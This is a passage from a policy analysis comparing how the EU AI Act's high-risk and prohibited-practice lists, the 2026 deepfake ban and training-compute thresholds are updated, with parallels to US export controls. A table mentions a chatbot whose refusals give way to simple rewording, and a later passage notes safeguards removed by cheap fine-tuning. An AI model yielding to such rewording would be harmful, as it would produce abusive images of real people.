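A delegated act enters into force if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months of receiving it. Either can extend that period by another three months. If both say early that they won't object, the act can enter into force sooner. These rules are in Article 97, as restated in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that also added the new ban. Under the EU treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. One government therefore can't block an addition to Annex III the way one Wassenaar member can block any change to the Wassenaar lists.

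Suppose the Commission decides to add motor insurance pricing, which several respondents to its 2025 consultation wanted and which fits an existing area, essential services. If it sends its act to Parliament and the Council on 1 March 2027, the entry could be in force in June, or in September if either asks for more time. By comparison, new Wassenaar controls have first applied to American exporters 14 to 30 months after a government proposed them. The EU's three to six months don't include the time the Commission needs to gather evidence and draft the act, so the comparison somewhat overstates the EU's speed.

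The Commission can't add a use that falls outside the eight areas, however dangerous it is. Adding one takes new legislation, which the Commission can propose at any time. The Commission doesn't have to review the area headings until 2 August 2028, and then only every four years, according to the European Commission's *Article 112* page.

When comparing risks, the European Commission must consider, among other things, how widely people are likely to use a system, what data it processes, and how much harm it has done or could do. But the Act doesn't specify whether a new use must be as risky as the most dangerous listed use or only the least dangerous one. When the Commission considered AI cameras that detect traffic offences, it compared them with the other law enforcement uses in Annex III and decided that they posed less risk, mainly because traffic offences usually have milder consequences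 than crimes. It might have decided differently if it had compared the cameras with software that watches students during tests, which Annex III also lists.

Article 6 exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider has to document its assessment that the system qualifies and register the system. The Commission can also change these exemptions by delegated act, so it can exempt more harmless systems without deleting a use from the list.

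### The first annual review

Article 112 requires the Commission to assess both lists once a year. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the first assessment did not appear until 20 May 2026, more than 21 months later.

The Act sets no test for new prohibitions, so the European Commission devised one with two conditions. A practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights without falling under an existing prohibition, and other EU legislation must leave a gap. The second condition avoids duplicate rules, but it can also keep a practice off the list because of a law that covers it in theory but not in practice. Wassenaar governments make a similar check when they state on the proposal form whether another regime already controls an item.

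The Commission consulted member states in May and June 2025 through four subgroups of the AI Board, where their representatives meet. Most of the states present saw no need to change the prohibitions, and nine confirmed this in writing. Many took the same view of Annex III, and seven confirmed that in writing. They thought changes would be premature because the prohibitions had applied for only a few months, the rules for enforcing them would not apply until August 2026, and the high-risk duties had not begun.

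A public consultation from 6 June to 18 July 2025 drew 547 responses, 150 of them from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Just over 10% of respondents proposed new prohibitions, and around 20% suggested additions to Annex III. The Commission reported that many others considered the lists adequate, but it counted everyone who left the question blank as satisfied. Since the consultation was mainly about how to implement the high-risk rules, some respondents may have had nothing to say about the lists.

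The Commission also analysed 3,791 incidents, dated from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025, from an OECD database that uses AI to collect reports, mostly from the media. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. About 30% (roughly 1,140) seemed relevant enough for closer analysis. Around two thirds of these concerned prohibited practices or something similar, and the rest concerned areas in Annex III.

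Beyond these rough shares, the Commission gave almost no figures, because many of the summaries were too short to classify reliably. The media also report visible harms more often. A fake video of a politician makes the news, but a tenant unfairly rejected by an AI system may not know that the landlord used one. The database is therefore likely to miss many of the harms that Annex III is meant to prevent.

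### What the Commission decided to watch

Apart from sexual deepfakes, the Commission found nothing that it thought justified an immediate amendment. It marked several uses for further monitoring.

Therapy chatbots raised the most difficult question about the list's structure. One member state asked whether they should count as high-risk, and many respondents had similar concerns about AI companions. The European Commission replied that EU medical device rules cover chatbots that meet the definition of a medical device, and that the most harmful of the others might fall under the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people. But it admitted that most of the rest match none of the uses in Annex III unless they recognise emotions.

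Whether the medical rules apply depends heavily on what a provider says its product is for. A provider can sell a chatbot as a "wellbeing" tool instead of a treatment for depression, and a lonely person can use a general-purpose chatbot as a therapist even if its provider never advertised it as one. The Commission also relied on the Act's duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, but that probably helps little, because people who open a therapy app usually know this already.

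Even if the Commission became convinced that these chatbots were dangerous, it might not be able to list them, because emotional support doesn't clearly belong in any of the eight areas. If it falls outside them, adding it would require legislation. AI systems for debt collection would be easier to add, because the Commission thought they could fall under two of the existing areas, essential services or the justice system.

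On scams, the Commission pointed to the existing ban on manipulation, which applies only if the harm is significant. Suppose a fraudster uses a voice-cloning system to take €200 from each of 10,000 people. The total loss is €2 million, but each victim's loss is modest. The ban mentions harm to a group as well as to one person, so an authority could argue that the total counts. The Commission wanted to see how member states interpret the requirement before it recommended any change.

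Many incidents involved political disinformation, mostly deepfake videos and images. Annex III lists systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour, but the maker of a general video generator doesn't intend it for that purpose. The Commission left the question to its forthcoming guidelines and pointed to other laws on online platforms and political advertising. A broader entry probably wouldn't help much against covert campaigns, since the people running them are unlikely to register their software and document its risks.

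One member state suggested a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission considered existing law sufficient, including a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems. That directive makes it a crime to supply a program designed primarily for such attacks. A general-purpose model that writes malware on request has many other uses, so its developer probably falls outside the directive. A ban limited to systems intended for malware would leave the same gap. The Act's separate duties for the largest models, which apply above a compute threshold, may cover some of it.

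Waiting for experience makes sense for the wording of existing entries, because authorities will learn from real cases whether, for example, recruiters understand which hiring tools count as high-risk. It makes less sense for missing entries, because the provider of an unlisted system has no high-risk duties, including the duty to report serious incidents, and inspectors have little routine reason to examine the system. The Commission partly addressed this by asking national authorities to look for systems that belong to a listed area but match no listed use, though systems outside every listed area could still escape notice.

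### How the EU added the deepfake ban

The review identified a gap for AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, but negotiators had agreed to close it before the review appeared.

Legislators knew about this danger when they adopted the AI Act. In 2019 an app called DeepNude turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. In May 2024, a month before they adopted the Act, Parliament and the Council adopted a directive on violence against women, which requires member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent. The AI Act required only that such images carry a label. Legislators therefore aimed the law at people who spread the images instead of companies that supplied the tools.

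| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 May 2025 | The incident data for the Commission's review end |
| 18 July 2025 | The consultation closes, after several respondents raise AI-generated nude images |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, without a deepfake ban |
| January 2026 | Sexual images made with Grok cause an international outcry |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agree on a text with the ban |
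| 20 May 2026 | The Commission publishes its first review |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and the Council sign the regulation |
| 27 July 2026 | The regulation enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban starts to apply |

Users of Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The review's incident data ended about seven months before this happened, so the data could not include it.

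The European Parliament gave its final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* press release. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the bill through Parliament, credited Parliament with fighting for the ban. The Council then approved the bill.

The ban took about 11 months from the outcry to its first day of application, and about half of that time was decision lag. This was faster than the Novichok amendment, which took 20 months even when counted only from the formal proposal. The ban moved this quickly because the Commission happened to have proposed an unrelated package of changes to the AI Act two months before the Grok scandal, so Parliament and the Council could add the ban to a bill they were already negotiating. A separate bill would have had to start from the beginning, and the AI Act itself took more than three years from proposal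 to adoption.

Because the ban was in that bill, members also had to vote on it together with a delay to the high-risk duties. Arba Kokalari, who steered the bill with McNamara, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The abstentions are therefore weak evidence of opposition to the ban itself.

The annual review had almost no effect on the timing. Its evidence included the problem as early as May 2025, but the Commission did not publish that finding before the scandal or include a ban in its November proposal. An annual review can reduce recognition lag only if someone acts on its evidence before a scandal makes the problem obvious.

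### What the ban covers

The ban covers systems intended to make such material. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly make it, unless they have adequate safeguards. The table shows how the ban applies to five imaginary cases.

| Case | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A website undresses uploaded photographs without checking consent | Banned | This is its intended purpose |
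| A chatbot refuses requests for nudes, but simple rewording works every time | Probably banned | Its safeguards don't work reliably |
| An open image model produces nudes of real people only after a user retrains it | Unclear | Retraining may be a "significant technical modification" |
| A web page about a politician links to an undressing app | Probably not banned | The page isn't an AI system |
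| A private person undresses a neighbour's photograph with a lawful tool | Not covered | The ban on use doesn't apply to private, non-professional activity |

A heavily used AI system will eventually produce almost anything, so the word "reproducible" helps by excluding one-off outputs. But the European Union did not specify how often an output must recur. If a tester makes the same request 100 times and gets three prohibited images, an authority has to decide whether that is reproducible.

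The text is also inconsistent about how well safeguards must work. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, while the preamble accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood in each specific case. A preamble can help a court interpret an article but can't override it, so a provider that relies on the milder wording takes a risk. The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A provider must also correct misuse that it observes or others report, so a filter that was adequate when the product went on sale may not remain so.

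Open image models are a harder case. A user can often add new abilities to one with a small extra file and an ordinary computer. If that counts as a significant modification, the original developer isn't responsible, although someone who offers the modified system to others may be. If it doesn't, the developer needs safeguards that still work after the change, which may be very difficult because the user controls the model.

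Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, asked for the rules to cover misuse of open models and also "gateway" sites, which place links to undressing apps next to a named person's biography or portrait. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. Fifty members, 46 of them women, appeared in sexual deepfakes or in connection with them. Eight were in manipulated images still online, and 22 were on gateway sites. Many of the people this industry targets therefore appear on pages that the ban on AI systems probably doesn't cover.

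The drafters also excluded harmless products. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It doesn't cover cartoons, clothes-fitting apps that expose nothing intimate, or edits that only brighten an existing nude photograph. Doctors can also use systems that produce intimate images in some cases when a patient cannot consent.

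The ban on child sexual abuse material has no exception for consent, but it allows activities for which national law provides a defence, such as police investigations and tests of a system's safeguards. The Wassenaar members took four years to add a comparable exemption for security researchers to the intrusion-software entry. The EU included its exemption from the start, but a tester in a country whose law has no such defence may still be at risk.

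### The first days of enforcement

On 2 December, the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which seemed to have disappeared, was subject to Estonian law. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU.

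One day is too short to judge a ban, and the sources disagree about how much the check proved. Austria's Green party asserted in a press release that none of the tested sites had effective safeguards (Grüne, 2026). *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), a report by the people behind the analysis, said more cautiously that outsiders could not verify the safeguards. This distinction hardly matters for a site that openly sells undressing, unless the site can show that it obtains the depicted person's consent.

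Responsibility for enforcement depends on how a company builds its system. The Commission's AI Office supervises an AI system if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, or if the system is built into a very large online platform. Grok meets both conditions, so the AI Office supervises it. A national authority normally supervises a small website that uses another company's model. According to The Brussels Times, 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban.

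Many of the undressing sites are therefore the responsibility of the authorities that are least ready. Companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but a fine is little use against an anonymous operator outside the EU. The Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent these tools from spreading. App stores and advertising networks may reduce a site's traffic by cutting it off, even if nobody can find its owner. Shultz and colleagues proposed legal duties of this kind for payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars as well.

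### Late guidelines and postponed duties

The Commission left many suggested changes to Annex III to be dealt with in its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Guidelines can settle what an entry means much faster than an amendment can, because they need neither legislation nor an objection period. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of systems that do and don't belong on the list, and the Commission can update those examples. The guidelines work rather like the notes that Wassenaar members attach to unclear entries.

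But guidelines can't add a use that the text leaves out, and they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. National authorities will probably follow the guidelines, so a provider that disagrees would need to be ready to defend its own reading.

The guidelines have been late as well. The Commission should have published them by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026), but the draft appeared 106 days later, on 19 May. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission then extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. It had apparently not done so by 5 December. If it adopts the text on 31 December, the guidelines will be almost 11 months late.

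Technical standards have taken even longer. The law presumes that a system meets the Act's requirements if it follows the official standards. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

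The missing standards were one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The start date for duties on Annex III uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028. In 2026, recruitment software can therefore be on the list while its supplier has none of the duties that go with listing. The implementation lag for Annex III, counted from the Act's entry into force, will be 40 months, much longer than for most Wassenaar entries.

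Some systems will be exempt for longer, because the requirements apply to products already on the market only if the provider changes their design significantly after the starting date. A company that first sells a recruitment system in November 2027 can go on selling the same version to new customers indefinitely without meeting the requirements. Developers update most AI products often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives them a reason to describe each update as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

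The postponement had a reasonable justification, since companies would have struggled to prove compliance without standards or, in some countries, an authority to consult. But it also delays the evidence needed to revise the list. The European Commission thought it would need at least a year of applying the prohibitions before it could evaluate them properly. A similar year for Annex III would end in December 2028. The first review was published almost 12 months after its incident data ended. At that pace, a review based on a full year of enforcement would appear in late 2029, and any resulting delegated act would take effect in 2030.

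The Act does not require the Commission to wait that long. Article 7 lets it consider potential harm as well as harm that has already happened. The next annual assessment is due in 2026, and the Commission plans to pay particular attention to the uses it marked for monitoring. As of 5 December 2026, it had apparently not published a second review.

### South Korea's open list

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the government add new areas to the law's list, a power that the Commission lacks. The list names ten areas in which AI may count as "high-impact", including drinking water, medical devices, decisions about jobs and loans, and the assessment of schoolchildren. A final item covers any other area that the government adds by presidential decree because of its significant effect on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

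South Korea's government can issue a decree without a vote in the National Assembly. If it decided that AI companions were dangerous, it could add them as a new area, even if no existing area was similar. It doesn't have to show that the new area is as risky as those already on the list. However, it cannot use a decree to delete any of the ten areas in the law, whereas the Commission can delete a listed use from Annex III.

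The South Korean list also has milder consequences. The law has no list of banned practices, and its highest administrative fine is 30 million won, or less than €20,000. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. In the EU, a company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Legislators may find it easier to give officials open-ended power when a mistaken listing costs companies relatively little. If the Commission could add whole areas on its own, it could impose much heavier costs on an industry that Parliament and the Council had never considered.

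## Training compute as a threshold

For the most capable AI models, the AI Act uses a training compute threshold instead of a list of uses. If a company trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The company must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, according to guidelines from the European Commission (2025). These duties apply even if nobody foresaw a particular misuse.

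But the threshold is useful only while training compute separates the models that cause concern from the rest, and chips and training methods keep improving. The United States had this problem with its limits on computer exports, which it raised five times between July 1999 and January 2002.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but nobody knows that for certain until it is built. Training compute is a rough substitute that lawmakers can use earlier. Models trained with more compute tend to do better on benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). A developer also has to plan a large training run and reserve the chips. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the AI Act's preamble, providers are therefore expected to know before training ends that they will cross the threshold.

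For a typical language model, developers use this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or word fragments in its training text. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

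Two of Meta's Llama models fall on either side of the EU's line.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 |

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

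A developer can do this sum before training starts, but outsiders need figures that many developers don't publish. When those figures are missing, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen-2.5 72B, which actually took 7.9 × 10^24, so it wrongly put the model above the threshold. Regulators therefore depend on what companies report for models near the threshold.

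### The rules and who can change them

| Rule | Threshold, in operations | Who can change the number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Commission, by delegated act | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | State legislature | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | State legislature | Signed in December 2025 |
| US executive order on AI | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Commerce Department | Issued in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
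| US export rule on model weights | 10^26 | Bureau of Industry and Security | Issued in January 2025, abandoned in May 2025 |

The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses a systemic risk, but either side can challenge that presumption. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The provider can argue at the same time that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk.

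The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the factors to consider, including the model's size, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence. The power to designate makes the compute rule less rigid than Annex III, because the Commission can apply it to an individual model without amending the rules.

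The official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page also requires the Commission to amend the threshold as technology evolves and lets it add benchmarks. The procedure is the same as for adding a high-risk use, except that changes aren't restricted to eight areas. The threshold is still 10^25, and the European Union did not change Articles 51 and 52 when it amended the Act in July 2026.

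Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, needs its own rule because thousands of people modify open models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Almost nobody who fine-tunes the model will use that much compute, so the rule exempts small developers, but it also exempts people who remove the model's safeguards with little compute.

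California's SB 53 sets a compute threshold that counts fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It can't change them itself, so changing the threshold requires new legislation.

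New York's legislature tried to cover distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 included models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above a compute threshold. It set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. The Commerce Department could update both thresholds, but President Trump revoked the order before the department did so.

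The other federal attempt was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a January 2025 rule that required licences to export the weights (the learned parameters) of some advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The rule's scope was to change as open models improved, with no licence needed for a closed model weaker than the best open one. Restricting exports of such a model would achieve little, because a foreign buyer could download a better one for free.

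If a developer anywhere had published the weights of a model stronger than every closed model trained with less than 3 × 10^26 operations, the control would have stopped covering those closed models without any vote. This would have prevented one kind of over-inclusion. But a single company could have loosened the control by publishing a model, however dangerous, and somebody would still have had to judge which model was stronger. The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, so nobody found out how this would work.

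### American limits on computer exports

The United States already used numerical limits on computing in the 1990s, when it measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required licences to export the faster ones. Under President George H. W. Bush, the government classed any machine above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. By the late 1990s, many ordinary personal computers exceeded that.

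In October 1995 President Clinton announced much higher limits, which reduced the number of individual licences for supercomputers by almost 90%, according to a 1998 U.S. Senate hearing. From January 1996 the limits depended on the destination. The table gives the limits above which an exporter needed a licence for about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. The figures come mainly from *Export Controls* (2000), by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, and from Johnson (2000), GAO's testimony to a Senate committee, also titled *Export Controls*.

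| Date of change | Limit for civilian buyers | Limit for military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 2,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 6,500 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 12,500 MTOPS, after six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new measure) | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new measure) |

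The Bureau of Export Administration (2001), now the Bureau of Industry and Security, published the limit of 85,000 MTOPS, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) records the increase to 190,000. The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in six years. The President replaced the figure of 12,500 MTOPS on August 30, 2000, the same month it was due to take effect.

Congress had tried to slow these changes. After Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons complexes obtained American supercomputers, it passed a law in 1997 that required exporters to give notice before selling computers rated above 2,000 MTOPS to the countries in the table. Officials then had ten days to object and demand a licence application. The President had to justify any change to the limits, and Congress had six months to review an increase in the notice level.

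Because of the delay, the thresholds rose at different times. The notice level rose to 28,000 MTOPS only at the end of February 2001, a month after the licence limit had gone up to 85,000. The control list entry, which followed the Wassenaar list, stayed at 28,000 MTOPS until December 2003, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), almost two years after the President had raised the licence limit to 190,000.

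Officials based the limits on forecasts of which computers would soon be on sale. In August 2000 manufacturers expected an eight-processor machine with a performance of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so the President set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS. The government reasoned that it couldn't control a product if factories would make tens of thousands of them each month. Johnson objected that the government relied on manufacturers' predictions about their next processors instead of actual sales.

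The new limit reflected how widely available computers had become, even though slower machines still had dangerous military uses. The designers of the Joint Strike Fighter, an American combat aircraft, had used computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments identified 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the President's report justifying the new limit discussed only 22. An earlier report had acknowledged that some military uses in the range newly freed from control would have needed control if the machines had been less common.

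People could get around even the higher limits by linking readily available computers into clusters. Such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit of August 2000. An Indian research centre had built one. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, noted that clusters were harder to operate than to build, so they were not a perfect substitute for supercomputers. But GAO concluded that licences for individual machines could not keep such computing power from countries of concern.

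MTOPS had also stopped being a good measure of performance. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and took little account of how fast data moved between processor and memory. It also counted simple operations that cheap processors could by then do very quickly for sound and video. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that counting these operations could double a machine's apparent scientific performance.

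The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision floating-point operations and multiplies them by a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector computers, specialised machines that were especially useful for military research, and 0.3 for other computers. If a vector computer and an ordinary cluster each perform 1 trillion such operations per second, the vector computer scores 0.9 weighted teraflops, which is above the limit of 0.75, and needs a licence. The cluster scores 0.3 and does not need one. The reform focused on the rarer vector computers because clusters could not be controlled.

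In August 2000 the President raised the MTOPS threshold with immediate effect. Replacing MTOPS itself took far longer, because officials first had to agree on what made a computer dangerous. GAO reported in December 2000 that experts considered the measure invalid, but the government did not finish reviewing it until 2004. Wassenaar agreed on a replacement in 2005, and American exporters could use it from April 2006.

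Officials also forgot to update some of the numbers. They repeatedly overlooked one figure in the licensing procedures, which stayed at 500 MTOPS while the main limit rose several times. The limit for exports to states that supported terrorism was about the performance of an Intel 386, a chip from 1985, and the Bureau kept that limit when it switched to the new unit in 2006.

The new measure corrected the ranking of machines, but they kept getting faster, so Wassenaar members raised the limit again at several plenaries, including those of 2009, 2011 and 2015. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) put the 2015 increase into American rules. By 2023 the limit had reached 70 weighted teraflops, more than 90 times the 2006 limit.

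### More models cross the line

When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, only a handful of models were above it, including OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the threshold and could not rule out 22 more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the research centre GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

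The American threshold of 10^26 is following the same pattern, a little later. The first model that Epoch AI placed above it was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Extrapolating from earlier trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its projections for 2027 ranged from about 10 models if investment stalled to 80 if it boomed.

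The projection assumed that the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold each year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be about a hundredth of the size of the largest run in three years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, warns that Congress can take several years to act, so a threshold in a federal bill could be well out of date before the bill becomes law.

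In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a draft bill that would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. Sacks attributed the draft to Anthropic and warned that it would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The proposed threshold is about 100 times lower than the roughly 10^27 operations that leading models now take to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

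That figure also suggests that growth has slowed. Epoch AI estimated Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, and the largest training runs seem to have only about doubled in size in the 21 months since. Both figures are rough, but if they are right, fewer models will cross 10^26 than the median projection implied. Most leading models would still exceed both thresholds, because falling hardware prices let more companies reach a fixed amount of compute even if the largest runs stop growing.

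### Strong models stay below it

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that rate has continued, performance that took 10^25 operations when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 now takes about 9 × 10^23, with a range of 2 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^24. These figures extrapolate from data that end in 2023, but even the slowest plausible rate would put such a model well below the EU's threshold.

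Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's training compute, which works out at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold. But it did better on a range of benchmarks than Inflection-2, which the company had trained with 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI listed Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 FLOP anyway, assuming it had used at least as much compute as its predecessor.

Distillation further reduces the compute needed. Suppose a strong model that uses a trillion parameters per token generates 100 billion tokens of worked solutions. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the solutions require 2 × 10^23 operations. A developer then trains a model with 30 billion parameters on those solutions and 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. The total is about 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the EU's threshold. The AI Act's preamble counts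 the compute used to generate synthetic data but doesn't mention the much larger amount used to train the strong model. The new model won't match the strong one at everything, but it may come close on the tasks covered by the solutions.

Reasoning models work through a problem at length when someone asks a question. The compute this takes isn't training compute, so it doesn't count towards any of these thresholds, but it can greatly improve the answers. In OpenAI's results from February 2025, its small reasoning model o3-mini solved 87% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics competition, while the larger GPT-4.5 solved 37%. Epoch AI believes o3-mini's training compute is below 10^25 FLOP and estimates GPT-4.5's at 6.4 × 10^25. GPT-4.5 still did better on general-knowledge questions in many languages, so training compute continued to predict breadth better than skill in mathematics.

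A company can also combine these methods, for example by distilling a strong reasoning model into a small one and running many copies of the small model together on one task. Builders of clusters did much the same with uncontrolled computers. The threshold applies to each model separately, so it doesn't measure what the copies can do together.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and argue that it shouldn't by itself determine what precautions a developer must take. They want regulators to use it as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look. Tests of what those models can do would then determine the precautions required.

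This answers the complaint about over-inclusion fairly well if crossing the threshold brings few duties. A start-up that only has to send a notification loses a few days of work. The EU's threshold is more burdensome, because a provider that crosses it takes on all the systemic-risk duties unless it persuades the Commission otherwise. Sacks's objection is strongest against a rule like this, since a large company can spread the cost of evaluations over far more revenue. California's revenue test meets part of the objection, but it also spares a well-funded laboratory that has built a powerful model and hasn't sold much yet.

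The filter argument is less convincing for models below the threshold. Sending a harmless model to the second stage wastes some effort, but a dangerous model below the threshold may never reach that stage. This is a reason to keep the threshold low, and to lower it as training becomes more efficient. The growing number of models is a reason to set it higher, because an authority can examine only so many of them properly.

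Officials could keep the number of covered models manageable by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. A threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, according to the GovAI forecast. Officials would not have to keep amending a figure, but they would need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may not publish.

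Whether the threshold should rise as models improve depends on the danger. The European Commission describes models with systemic risk as the most advanced "at that point in time", and notes that society may adapt to more capable models. That is plausible for some risks, such as hacking. Once companies have used a model to find and repair flaws in their software, a model of the same strength is less useful to hackers. Adaptation is much less plausible for biological weapons, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a rival trains a larger one. A rising threshold would still stop covering that model, just as the export limits stopped covering computers that could still design submarines.

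A regulator could instead set two thresholds, a low, fixed one for notification and a higher one for the expensive evaluations, which would move with the compute used to train frontier models. The Commission's power to designate individual models would cover some of the models between the two. But the Commission would need evidence of what such a model can do, and the Act doesn't require providers of models below its threshold to run the risk evaluations that would provide it.

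## Measured capability as a threshold

A capability threshold applies once tests or expert judgement show that a model has a particular dangerous ability, or fail to rule it out. With this kind of threshold, training compute is at most a first filter for choosing which models to test.

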